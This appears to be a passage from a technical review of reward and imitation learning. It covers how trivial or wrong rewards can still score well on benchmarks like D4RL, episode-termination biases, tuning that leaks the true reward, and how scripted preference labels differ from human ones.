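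Mechergui and Sreedharan's own method assumes that the robot knows the person's model of the world. The robot works out which states every optimal policy would visit in that model and which states none would. It then looks for a policy that visits the first set and avoids the second in the real world, and asks about particular states when it can't find one. In grid tasks with up to 144 squares, it needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average. The resulting policies met every expectation, but the simulated users always answered correctly. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence about the intended one, violated between about 1 and 6 expectations on average. This version asked no questions and left out the original method's main inference step, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how the original would perform.

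People's beliefs about the agent's abilities can also affect their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a rater who prefers the shorter of two paths because they wrongly expect the trained agent to follow it perfectly. If the agent will make mistakes on that path, a preference for the longer one could produce a better policy. In a human study, priming people to hold different beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The same label can therefore reflect what someone wants or what they think the agent can do.

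### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

Behaviour doesn't provide enough information for the learner to infer people's beliefs along with their rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to as unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, a policy supplies 20 independent probabilities, but the reward alone has 30 unknown values and the beliefs add another 270.

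The tea drinker can show how beliefs and rewards trade off. Suppose tea is worth 1 to her, coffee is worth some unknown amount, and she gets nothing if she orders coffee and the machine is broken:

| Her belief that the machine works | Value of coffee to her | Expected value of ordering it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Her orders would be the same in all three cases. But if the machine does work, she would be better off with coffee in the first case and with tea in the last.

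Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An analyst can then estimate those probabilities from data and infer the reward. With further restrictions on the reward, the analyst may even be able to identify the discount factor. If the machine always works, assuming rational expectations means choosing the last row of the table. A learner that made the same assumption about the supervisor with the two switches would conclude that the supervisor wanted the unsafe state. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when relevant states are omitted, the learned reward can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints. The driver who never took the shortcut because she hadn't heard of it is one example.

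Changing a belief but not the reward can separate the two. If someone tells the tea drinker that the machine works and she starts ordering coffee most of the time, the first row fits best, but if she still usually orders tea, the last row fits best. This test assumes that she believes what she hears and that her taste in drinks hasn't changed.

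## Control benchmarks that can be solved without the learned reward

A method that is wrong about what people believe, notice or prefer will learn the wrong reward. An agent trained on that reward can still do well on some simulated tasks, because the recorded data, the rule that ends an episode or the choice of training settings can supply most of what the agent needs. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is any good.

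### How much the learned reward contributes

Papers on reward learning usually compare an agent trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward. If the two score 95 and 100, the results table shows 95%. To find out how much the learned reward contributed, an experimenter also has to train an agent on a trivial reward, such as zero for every step. Then

share of gain = (L − T) / (G − T),

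where L, T and G are the scores with the learned, trivial and true rewards. If the trivial reward gives 90, the share is (95 − 90)/(100 − 90) = 0.5. The learned reward supplied 5 of the 10 points that a reward could add on this task, and the agent would have scored 90 without it.

A share of 1 means the learned reward was as useful as the true one, and a negative share means it was less useful than a trivial one. The measure becomes unreliable when G and T are close. In the example, the share would be 0.38 if the trivial reward had scored 92, and 0.58 if it had scored 88. If T is as high as G, the share has no meaning and the task can't test a reward at all. All three agents need the same training algorithm and amount of tuning. Since some constants suit some tasks, T should be the best of several trivial scores.

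### Trivial rewards on D4RL

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this kind of control on D4RL, a popular collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour. They replaced every reward in 17 datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. The results below are for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an algorithm that copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better returns than expected. They are rounded to whole numbers and listed from the largest loss to the smallest. The loss is the gap between the true reward's score and the best of the other three scores, as a percentage of the gap between the true reward's score and the worst.

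| Dataset | Loss (%) | Random policy | Zero reward | Constant reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 87 | 50 | 55 | 57 | 104 |
| Maze2D-medium | 86 | 45 | 35 | 31 | 135 |
| Flow-merge-random | 58 | 117 | 86 | 85 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 20 | −286 | −48 | −49 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 11 | −286 | 561 | 402 | 670 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 5 | −286 | 3,830 | 3,935 | 4,138 |
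| HalfCheetah-medium | 3 | −286 | 3,898 | 3,984 | 4,096 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 1 | 18 | 587 | 616 | 623 |
| Flow-ring-random | 0 | −166 | −44 | −43 | −43 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 0 | −286 | 493 | 511 | 468 |
| Hopper-expert | 0 | 18 | 428 | 617 | 572 |
| Hopper-medium | 0 | 18 | 964 | 1,193 | 1,152 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 0 | 18 | 955 | 1,127 | 1,046 |
| Hopper-random | 0 | 18 | 29 | 130 | 123 |

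The last part of each dataset's name describes the log. "Random" means random actions, "medium" a partly trained agent, "expert" a fully trained one, and "replay" a mixture from many stages of training. On nine of the ten datasets for HalfCheetah (a running robot) and Hopper (a hopping one), the loss was less than 12%. On four of the Hopper datasets, a constant reward did better than the true one.

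The mazes and the traffic-merging task did need a reward. In the maze logs, a ball rolls to one random place after another, so copying them doesn't lead to any particular goal. The other three datasets show a robot arm in a kitchen. Shin and colleagues report losses of 25%, 17% and 0% for these, but they round the scores to one decimal place. On the second dataset, the constant reward scores 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, so their formula gives no loss rather than the reported 17%.

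Five datasets with losses of about 20% or more were kept for testing learned rewards, but a dataset can pass that threshold and still be a poor test. On HalfCheetah-random, the true reward raised the score from −48 to 11, while agents trained on the medium log scored about 4,100. Random movements hardly ever make the robot run, so even a perfect reward achieves little. On HalfCheetah-expert, the agent scored only 468 with the true reward. AWR evidently made poor use of the expert log, so agents trained with the trivial rewards had only a low score to match.

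AWR can do well without a reward because it then becomes behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged actions. If every reward is zero, no action looks better than any other, so AWR gives them all equal weight. The constant reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, probably because Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a positive constant rewards it for staying upright. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, and neither trivial reward was consistently better on its datasets.

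Shin and colleagues also report scores for rewards learned from comparisons, which a program labelled using the true reward. They set a random policy to 0 and the true reward to 100. Putting the trivial rewards on the same scale gives the share of gain:

| Dataset | Best trivial reward | Learned reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 13 | 93.5 | 0.93 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11 | 86.4 | 0.88 |
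| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 89 | 91.0 | 0.21 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 95 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 99 | 81.4 | Below 0 |

The learned reward supplied almost nine tenths of the possible gain on the larger maze but about a fifth on HalfCheetah-medium-expert, even though the method scored higher on HalfCheetah-medium-expert. On Hopper-medium-expert, a constant reward would have done much better than the learned one. The shares for the last three datasets are rough, because their denominators are small and each score averages only three runs. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, another way of choosing the comparisons scored 94.0, for a share of −0.3, so a gap of 6 points there separates a reward as good as the true one from a reward worse than a constant.

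A better test uses one log for several conflicting goals, and Shin and colleagues built some such tasks. In one, the log contains random movements of a cart with a pole attached, and the user may want the pole to balance, spin clockwise or spin anticlockwise. No single trivial reward could produce both directions of spin. The pole spun clockwise, with the cart in view, for an average of 71 of every 200 steps in the log and 128 after training. For anticlockwise spin, the figures were 72 and 190.

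### Why a wrong reward can still produce good behaviour

Agents trained on wrong rewards sometimes outperform the behavior in their training data, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. Besides the true reward, they used three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On Hopper, all three often led to better policies than the one that had collected the data.

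Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithm combined with a bias in the data. An offline algorithm can't test actions that are missing from its log, so many such algorithms treat their outcomes as bad. Suppose that every reward is zero, an episode can last 1,000 steps, and the algorithm subtracts 1 for each future step missing from the log. If the robot falls after 200 steps, the log stops there, and the missing 800 steps add up to a penalty of 800. If the robot stays up for the whole episode, there is no penalty. The algorithm therefore learns to keep the robot upright, although falling doesn't affect the reward.

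When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they removed the terminal steps from the logs for Hopper and for Walker2d, a walking robot. Otherwise, an algorithm could have treated a fall as an ending with a value of zero, which is better than a long run of negative rewards.

They prove a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to maximising the return under whatever rewards the log contains, subject to never leaving the situations that the log covers. If every policy that satisfies this constraint is nearly optimal for the true reward, the rewards in the log make no difference. The proof assumes that the log covers everything the best policy would do.

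The experiments mostly fit this account. In Hopper-random, Hopper-medium and Walker2d-medium, longer episodes have higher returns, and the two algorithms with provable pessimism generally did well when trained on wrong rewards. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, and policies trained on wrong rewards there usually did no better than imitation. The medium-replay logs for Hopper and Walker2d come from many different policies, so they contain both good and bad ways of staying upright. Policies trained on those logs with wrong rewards generally did worse than policies trained with the true reward.

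That last result conflicts with the table from Shin and colleagues, in which Hopper-medium-replay needed no reward. The most likely reason is the algorithm, since AWR gained nothing from the true reward on that dataset. Results also varied by algorithm within Li and colleagues' experiments, where conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on every Walker2d dataset when given wrong rewards. A control run with one algorithm therefore doesn't show whether another algorithm needs the reward.

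A similar bias appeared in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. Successful attempts in the logs ended at the goal, while failures ran out of time after 500 steps. Given wrong rewards, the two pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat behavioural cloning, even for goals that were not in the data. Li and colleagues advise researchers to report scores with wrong rewards next to the score with the true reward. They also warn that if the bias in a log works against what the user wants, even the correct reward might not produce the right behaviour.

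### The same datasets in newer work

Researchers were still testing preference learning on these datasets in 2026. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from ten labelled comparisons and uses a pretrained video model to label thousands more. Four of its eight simulated tasks are the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, and the other four come from Meta-World. The main table compares the method with eight earlier ones and with the true reward, but not with a trivial reward.

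Some of these tasks clearly depend on the reward. On Hopper-medium-replay, policies trained with the same algorithm scored 36.5 using a reward fitted to the ten labelled pairs alone, 91.1 using the new method, and 87.5 using the true reward. Walker2d-medium-expert is harder to interpret because the corresponding scores were close together, at 103.4, 108.1 and 109.9. If a zero reward would have scored 50 there, the ten-label reward achieved 89% of the improvement from the zero reward to the true reward, and the new method achieved 97%. If a zero reward would have scored 100, those shares are 34% and 82%.

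Luu and colleagues' experiment with a real robot arm is better evidence that their reward matters. Half of the 50 recorded attempts at each task had failed, so imitation would copy failures as well as successes. When the task was to lift a banana, behavioural cloning succeeded in 20% of trials, training with a reward fitted to five labelled pairs succeeded in 50%, and the new method succeeded in 80%. Each method had only ten trials, so chance may explain part of the difference.

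### When the end of an episode gives the task away

Li and colleagues' agents learned from where the log stopped. An agent that practises in a simulator can also learn from the end of an episode, because it receives no further reward after that. The effect is best understood in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a network called the discriminator estimates D, the probability that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent earns more for steps that look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that two common formulas for this reward have a fixed sign:

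- −log(1 − D) is always positive, so each extra step pays something, and the agent has a reason to stay alive.
- log D is always negative, so each extra step costs something, and the agent has a reason to finish.

Both incentives exist even if the discriminator has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues showed this by fixing D at 0.5, which makes the first formula give a reward of 0.69 at every step. On Hopper, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations and did better than behavioural cloning.

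The same formula backfires when the task is to finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. The agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator compares how often each of them takes each step:

| Step | Expert's share | Agent's share | D | Reward |
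|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the agent's detour earns 2.44, so training would favour the detour. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other. Circling forever then earns more than finishing at any γ above about 0.62. The problem also appeared in practice when Kostrikov and colleagues used this formula to teach a simulated robot arm from 600 human demonstrations, and the agent failed completely.

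### Removing the clue

Kostrikov and colleagues' correction is to add an absorbing state, s_a, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns to judge this state as it would any other. The return from the final step T changes from r(s_T, a_T) to

r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(s_a) / (1 − γ).

If D is 0.5 everywhere, including in s_a, the agent now earns 0.69 per step forever whatever it does, so a discriminator that has learned nothing no longer rewards it for prolonging or shortening the episode. After training, ending the episode brings a high return only if the expert also ends it.

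*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested the absorbing-state correction in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. Without the absorbing state, the positive formula did much better than the others in tasks where longer episodes go with better behaviour. That advantage disappeared when the absorbing state was added. Orsini and colleagues infer that much of the earlier success came from the bias towards long episodes rather than from imitation.

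The correction works less well when an episode can end in several ways. In one of Jena and colleagues' grid tasks, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. Every door leads to the same absorbing state, so an agent that opens the wrong one loses little more than one step's reward. In tasks like this, both the corrected method and the log D formula produced poor policies. With a constant discriminator, log D solved simpler tasks with a single ending without any demonstrations.

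Jena and colleagues recommend the reward formula log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign and did better on the tasks with several endings. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent may learn to end the episode as soon as it can. Jena and colleagues' argument for the formula doesn't cover this stage, because it assumes an agent that can already follow the expert.

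Christiano and colleagues had taken a simpler approach and removed variable-length episodes. In Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of the game from the agent, so play became one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, their scripted teacher penalized the end of a game, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. The drawback is that fixed-length episodes can also hide a wrong constant in the learned reward, which does no harm until the agent can end the episode.

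*DERAIL* (2020) introduced what it describes as the first suite of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning, and its environments are available in an open-source collection called seals. Each task isolates one ability, so a failure is easier to interpret than a low score on a complex benchmark. Shin and colleagues cite *DERAIL* for the finding that hiding the rewards in a standard benchmark often doesn't make it a hard enough test, because an agent can solve it with a constant reward of +1 or −1. Results on the diagnostic tasks also depended heavily on implementation details.

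### Tuning on the reward that the method lacks

Information about the true reward can also enter when someone tunes an algorithm's settings, called hyperparameters. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, criticised the usual practice of training many agents and keeping the settings that earned the most true reward. Anyone who had that reward could train an agent on it directly and wouldn't need imitation.

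The experiment measured the effect using more than 10,000 agents, trained with three imitation algorithms on nine simulated tasks. Each simulated user tried 25 random settings and kept the policy that looked best by some measure. Each training run had 20 checkpoints, so a user who could stop training early chose from 500 policies.

When the users chose by true reward, all three algorithms matched or beat the expert on almost every task. An imitator shouldn't beat the expert it copies, and Hussenot and colleagues argue that selecting by true reward produced this result. On the tasks with a simulated robot hand, each algorithm scored much lower when the users had to choose without the true reward. The reported scores were therefore too high. The most reliable substitute was the distance between the states the agent visited and those the expert visited. Users who chose both the algorithm and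 its settings by this distance still came close to the expert's score.

A small drop in score can greatly change the share of gain. In the example with scores of 95, 90 and 100, suppose tuning without the true reward lowers the learned reward's score from 95 to 92 and leaves the others unchanged. The share then drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

Practice has only partly changed. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) reports results with and without using the true reward to choose the policy, and finds that the scores of two adversarial methods vary widely without it. But *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) still chose the settings that gave each algorithm the highest average reward in the environment. Luu and colleagues report scores from the end of training instead of the best score during training, which avoids one form of selection.

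Real robots often have no true reward to measure, and testing every saved version of a policy is slow. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks the versions by comparing their predicted actions with recordings of successful attempts. The score doesn't penalize errors no larger than the usual differences between recorded actions in similar situations. A large error reduces the weight of all later predictions, because a robot that has dropped a cup won't reach the later states in the recording. On eight simulated tasks, the ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with actual success, compared with 0.52 for the average training loss on held-out demonstrations and −0.22 for the squared error in the actions. The method doesn't need a reward function, but someone still has to identify the successful recordings.

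### Demonstrations from trained agents

The demonstrations in these benchmarks often come from an agent trained on the true reward. Orsini and colleagues compared such artificial demonstrations with human ones on two robot-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and found that the best design choices differed. With artificial demonstrations, the reward formula log D − log(1 − D) worked best, and showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) worked best, and including the actions made the results worse.

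Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. People pause to think, and they may choose different actions in the same situation. The human demonstrators also decided when they had finished, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps. The benchmark's reward is highest when the door is fully open, but some demonstrators stopped before that point, so they weren't quite pursuing the reward used for scoring. Two tasks are too few to show which design is best for human data in general, but enough to show that a ranking based on artificial demonstrations may not hold for human ones.

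Researchers also thinned out the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues followed earlier work in keeping only every twentieth step, to make the task harder. They acknowledge that behavioural cloning is competitive with the original adversarial method when the demonstrations are complete, so part of that method's reported advantage over cloning depended on discarding 95% of the data. Hussenot and colleagues used complete demonstrations because they saw little practical reason to thin them out.

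Artificial demonstrations and scores based on the true reward are still common. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) found that reward-based scores were the most widely used measures of success. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) uses datasets from trained teachers and a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. On that scale, the Hopper agent that Kostrikov and colleagues trained with a constant discriminator would score about 0.3, although it learned nothing from the expert.

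## Scripted labels and human labels compared

Comparison labels in robotics benchmarks are usually computed from the true reward by a script, and many of the demonstrations also come from the true reward. Scripted labels cost almost nothing, are unaffected by fatigue, and can be reproduced by other researchers. They also satisfy most of the assumptions that a real person might violate. A method that does well with scripted labels may therefore do worse with human ones, and the ranking of methods may change.

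### How a scripted teacher works

The scripted teacher adds up the true reward of every step in each of two clips and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. If the steps of clip A earn 2, 0 and 1, and those of clip B earn 1, 1 and 0.5, the label favors A by 3 to 2.5. The learner then fits a reward function to such labels with the Bradley–Terry model and trains a policy on it. The benchmark scores the policy by adding up the true reward over whole episodes. The labels and the score therefore come from the same reward, and the learner's assumption that the teacher sums rewards is correct. A person might instead prefer clip B because it was steadier or, as the regret model predicts, because the decisions in it were better.

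The program also has a single reward that never changes, and it reads the simulator's state directly instead of watching a video, which can give it information that people lack. For example, the standard rewards for the simulated robots penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their tasks because people can't see torques in a clip.

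Their program always picks the clip with the higher total and calls equal totals a tie. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead draws each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so even the teacher's mistakes follow the formula the learner assumes. The paper also judges a learned reward by the probability the same formula gives to held-out labels.

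### Teachers that make mistakes

B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021, added scripted teachers with deliberate flaws. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) describes some of them: one is short-sighted, one makes mistakes, and one treats clips with similar returns as equally good. It also reports that an error rate of only 10% made agents perform poorly.

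Researchers usually simulate mistakes by flipping every label with the same probability, whatever the clips show. Li and colleagues argue that people's mistakes depend on what they are looking at. Two clips may look almost the same, or an important detail may be hard to see, such as a ball that is barely visible. Their noisy teacher prefers clip A with probability

P_noisy(A) = P(A)·(1 − N(A,B)) + P(B)·N(A,B),

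where P(A) is the probability that a teacher without these flaws prefers A, and N(A,B) is the chance of a flip for this pair. If N is constant, the errors are uniform. In the other versions, N depends on how similar the clips are, how large the robot's torques are, or how unsure the current reward model is about the pair.

The main experiments used RIME, a method that filters out labels that disagree too strongly with the current reward model. The table shows the average final return on two simulated robots when 10% or 40% of the labels were wrong:

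| Where the errors fall | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, at random | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 |
| Mostly similar clips | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure about | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 |
| A mix of the last two | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 |

With 40% of labels wrong, the Walker agent scored three times as much when the errors fell on similar clips as when they were random. The HalfCheetah agent learned almost nothing when the errors fell on pairs the reward model was unsure about. The averages cover only five runs, with wide variation, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger ones show that the error rate alone is a poor predictor of how much harm the errors do.

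Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, a four-legged robot. They infer that a filter built for uniform errors may not generalise. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because one of four equally good methods would miss first place 75% of the time. By that standard, RIME lost its advantage on HalfCheetah but kept some of it on the other two robots. All the teachers were programs or AI models, and Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how often people make these kinds of mistakes.

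### How often researchers test with people

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Only 22 tested their methods with people other than the authors. Of these, 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants' backgrounds in enough detail. Eighteen gave the number of participants, which ranged from 4 to 143 with a median of 19.

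The original papers on PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE, MRN, RIME and B-Pref used no outside participants. Muslimani and Taylor add their method to the first four of these. Much of the original evidence for the field's standard baselines therefore comes from scripted teachers or from authors judging their own agents.

The survey's sample may favour papers that copied PEBBLE's scripted evaluation, because Muslimani and Taylor found studies through Google searches and by looking at papers that cite either Christiano and colleagues or PEBBLE. They left out preprints and purely theoretical work. They also left out anything on language models, so the result doesn't apply to RLHF for chatbots. One 2023 paper appears in their list twice, once with human participants and once without. Counting it once leaves 44 studies, of which either 48% or half used outside participants, depending on how that paper is classified.

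A study can also count as human-tested when most of its evidence comes from scripted labels. The survey puts Christiano and colleagues in the human-tested group, but their ablations used only scripted labels. Their finding that new labels must be collected throughout training is therefore based on scripted labels.

### Scores with both kinds of label

Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted labels directly. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on one robot, where they did better. On most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Possible reasons for the shortfall include labelling mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a narrow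 range of behaviour.

Human labels worked better than scripted labels on two tasks. For Ant, another four-legged robot, the instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which proved useful. In the driving game Enduro, contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. The resulting agent outscored an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. That agent explored at random and rarely overtook other cars. In Q*bert, however, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

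These results compare one run with human labels on each task with the average of five scripted runs for the robots and three for the games. One of the authors supplied the human labels for two robots. The instructions may also have narrowed the gap between human and scripted labels. The researchers told contractors to judge the hopping robot first by how far its centre moved to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. They told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and in the games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This is close to asking people to judge by partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that a similar change of wording could shift people's answers towards partial return.

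Muslimani and Taylor tested whether an advantage found with scripted labels also appears with human labels. Their method starts with 50,000 steps of random behaviour and gives each step the lowest reward possible in the task. It trains the reward model on these steps before anyone provides feedback, so the model starts out giving random behaviour low reward. The agent also trains on the same data for a while, so that its first clips show something new. With scripted labels, adding this method to four algorithms on nine tasks significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 cases and never made either significantly worse.

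They then recruited 16 people. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, using 40 comparisons, and 12 did the same for a pole on a cart, using 48. Three people did both tasks. Each participant provided labels for one run of PEBBLE and one run with the new method added. On both tasks, the new method still did significantly better in final score or speed of learning. On the cart task, it also did about as well with human labels as with scripted ones.

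The ranking of these two methods therefore held, at least on two easy tasks chosen because they need few comparisons. Twelve of the 16 participants had expertise in AI or machine learning. All 16 watched examples of success and failure and received advice, such as to prefer the clip in which the pole swings higher. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between groups of participants, but the groups were very small. On the pendulum task, the final score averaged 642 for participants with a computer science background and 328 for the others. A test on seven people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

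Luu and colleagues also repeated some of their experiments with human labels. They took existing labels for the walking and hopping robots and collected new ones for the robot-arm tasks from four people outside robotics:

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
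| Door-open | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer-open | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate-slide | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep-into | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

More than three quarters of the drop in the average comes from Walker2d-medium-expert. Without that dataset, the averages would be 73.7 with scripted labels and 72.9 with human labels. The drop on that dataset is larger than it looks, because a reward of zero for every step scored 100.7 there. With scripted labels, the method achieved about 80% of the improvement that the true reward offers over a zero reward, but with human labels it scored lower than the zero reward.

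Scripted labels aren't always better than human labels. On Hopper-medium-replay, Luu and colleagues used human labels even for their main results, because scripted labels remained ineffective for all the methods, however many they provided. Their headline average for the walking and hopping robots therefore mixes the two kinds of label, and the results influenced which kind they used. The table above covers only their own method, not its eight competitors, so it can't show whether the ranking of methods changes with human labels.

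### When people's labels contradict the true reward

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked human labels against the true reward on two datasets in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time on pen-human and 55% on pen-cloned, and the paper calls them "exceptionally noisy".

Noise alone doesn't easily explain a figure above 50%. Someone who chose by flipping a coin would contradict the reward half the time, and someone who sometimes judged correctly would contradict it less often. Chance could account for the excess if there were few labels. With 100 labels, a coin would produce at least 60 contradictions about 3% of the time and at least 55 about 18% of the time. With several hundred, 60% would be very strong evidence that the raters were judging something other than the reward. For example,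 they may have preferred clips in which the hand turned the pen a long way towards its target, even if the pen earned more reward in the other clip because it was close to the target from the start.

Having people label the same pairs more than once could help to tell these explanations apart. If they gave the same answers again, or agreed with one another on most pairs, their disagreement with the reward would look like a different preference or a shared misunderstanding, whereas random changes in their answers would look like noise. Calling every such disagreement an error assumes that the raters should have wanted what the benchmark rewards.

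Agents trained on these labels also scored surprisingly well on the true reward. The method of Yang and colleagues scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, and an earlier method called DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1. But when Yang and colleagues randomly flipped scripted labels on four Quadruped tasks, the preference-based methods scored lower as the error rate approached 50%. The labels may have mattered less for the pen because Yang and colleagues' method included a term for imitating the recorded actions on those datasets. Running the method with a trivial reward would test this.

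The contradictions may also have done little harm because of which pairs they affected. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the teacher to compare images of a pole on a cart, and 45.8% of its labels were wrong. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, so the learned reward could still separate good positions from bad ones. But on a harder task, getting a robot arm to push a ball into a goal, the same model was wrong 46.3% of the time and the agent failed. The 60% and 55% figures therefore can't show how bad the pen labels were for learning unless we also know which pairs they concerned.

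### When the ranking is at risk

When two methods differ in something unrelated to the labels, scripted labels are more likely to give misleading scores than misleading rankings. For example, Muslimani and Taylor's pretraining helps because random behaviour is bad at these tasks, which is also true when a person gives the labels. Worse labels may lower the scores of both methods, but there is no obvious reason for them to reverse the ranking.

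The ranking is less reliable when a method's advantage depends on a pattern that the program guarantees. RIME assumes that wrong labels will stand out from the reward model's predictions, and its advantage on HalfCheetah disappeared when they didn't. SURF, which uses its own reward model to label more clips, often came last in the same comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that these extra labels amplified the teacher's mistakes.

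Active querying, in which the learner chooses which clips to ask about, has a similar weakness. Zhou and Biyik choose the pair with the highest expected information gain,

gain = H(label) − average of H(label | reward),

where H is uncertainty in bits and the average runs over the rewards that the learner still considers possible. The second term comes from the assumed feedback model. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. On one pair of clips, they disagree about which return is higher, and each puts the difference at 1. With β = 1, the expected gain is only 0.16 bits, because even a teacher who follows the model would often pick the worse clip. On another pair, each puts the difference at 5, and the expected gain is 0.94 bits.

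The learner will ask about the second pair, and a scripted teacher will almost always give the informative answer. But if a person can't see what makes the clips different and guesses, the answer carries no information, and the learner will still multiply the odds between the two rewards by about 148. Choosing pairs at random wouldn't seek out such cases, so a method that beats random selection with scripted labels could lose to it with people. Even with scripted labels, Christiano and colleagues found that a simpler rule, picking the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, made performance worse on some tasks.

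With scripted labels and a budget of 60 questions, the active version of Zhou and Biyik's method learned more efficiently than the other methods on most of the 12 tasks. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers, since their method is designed to learn one person's preferences. The workers may also have judged the clips by something other than summed reward, which would make the labels harder to predict even if all the workers agreed.

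However, a change in ranking doesn't always come from the labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with scripted labels, LiRE beat DPPO on average in three of four groups of tasks. With human labels on pen-human, DPPO scored 76.3 and LiRE only 4.5. But the task had changed as well as the source of the labels, and Yang and colleagues attribute LiRE's low score to its need for clips that appear in several comparisons. On a button-pressing task, also with human labels, LiRE scored 70.0 and DPPO 50.4.

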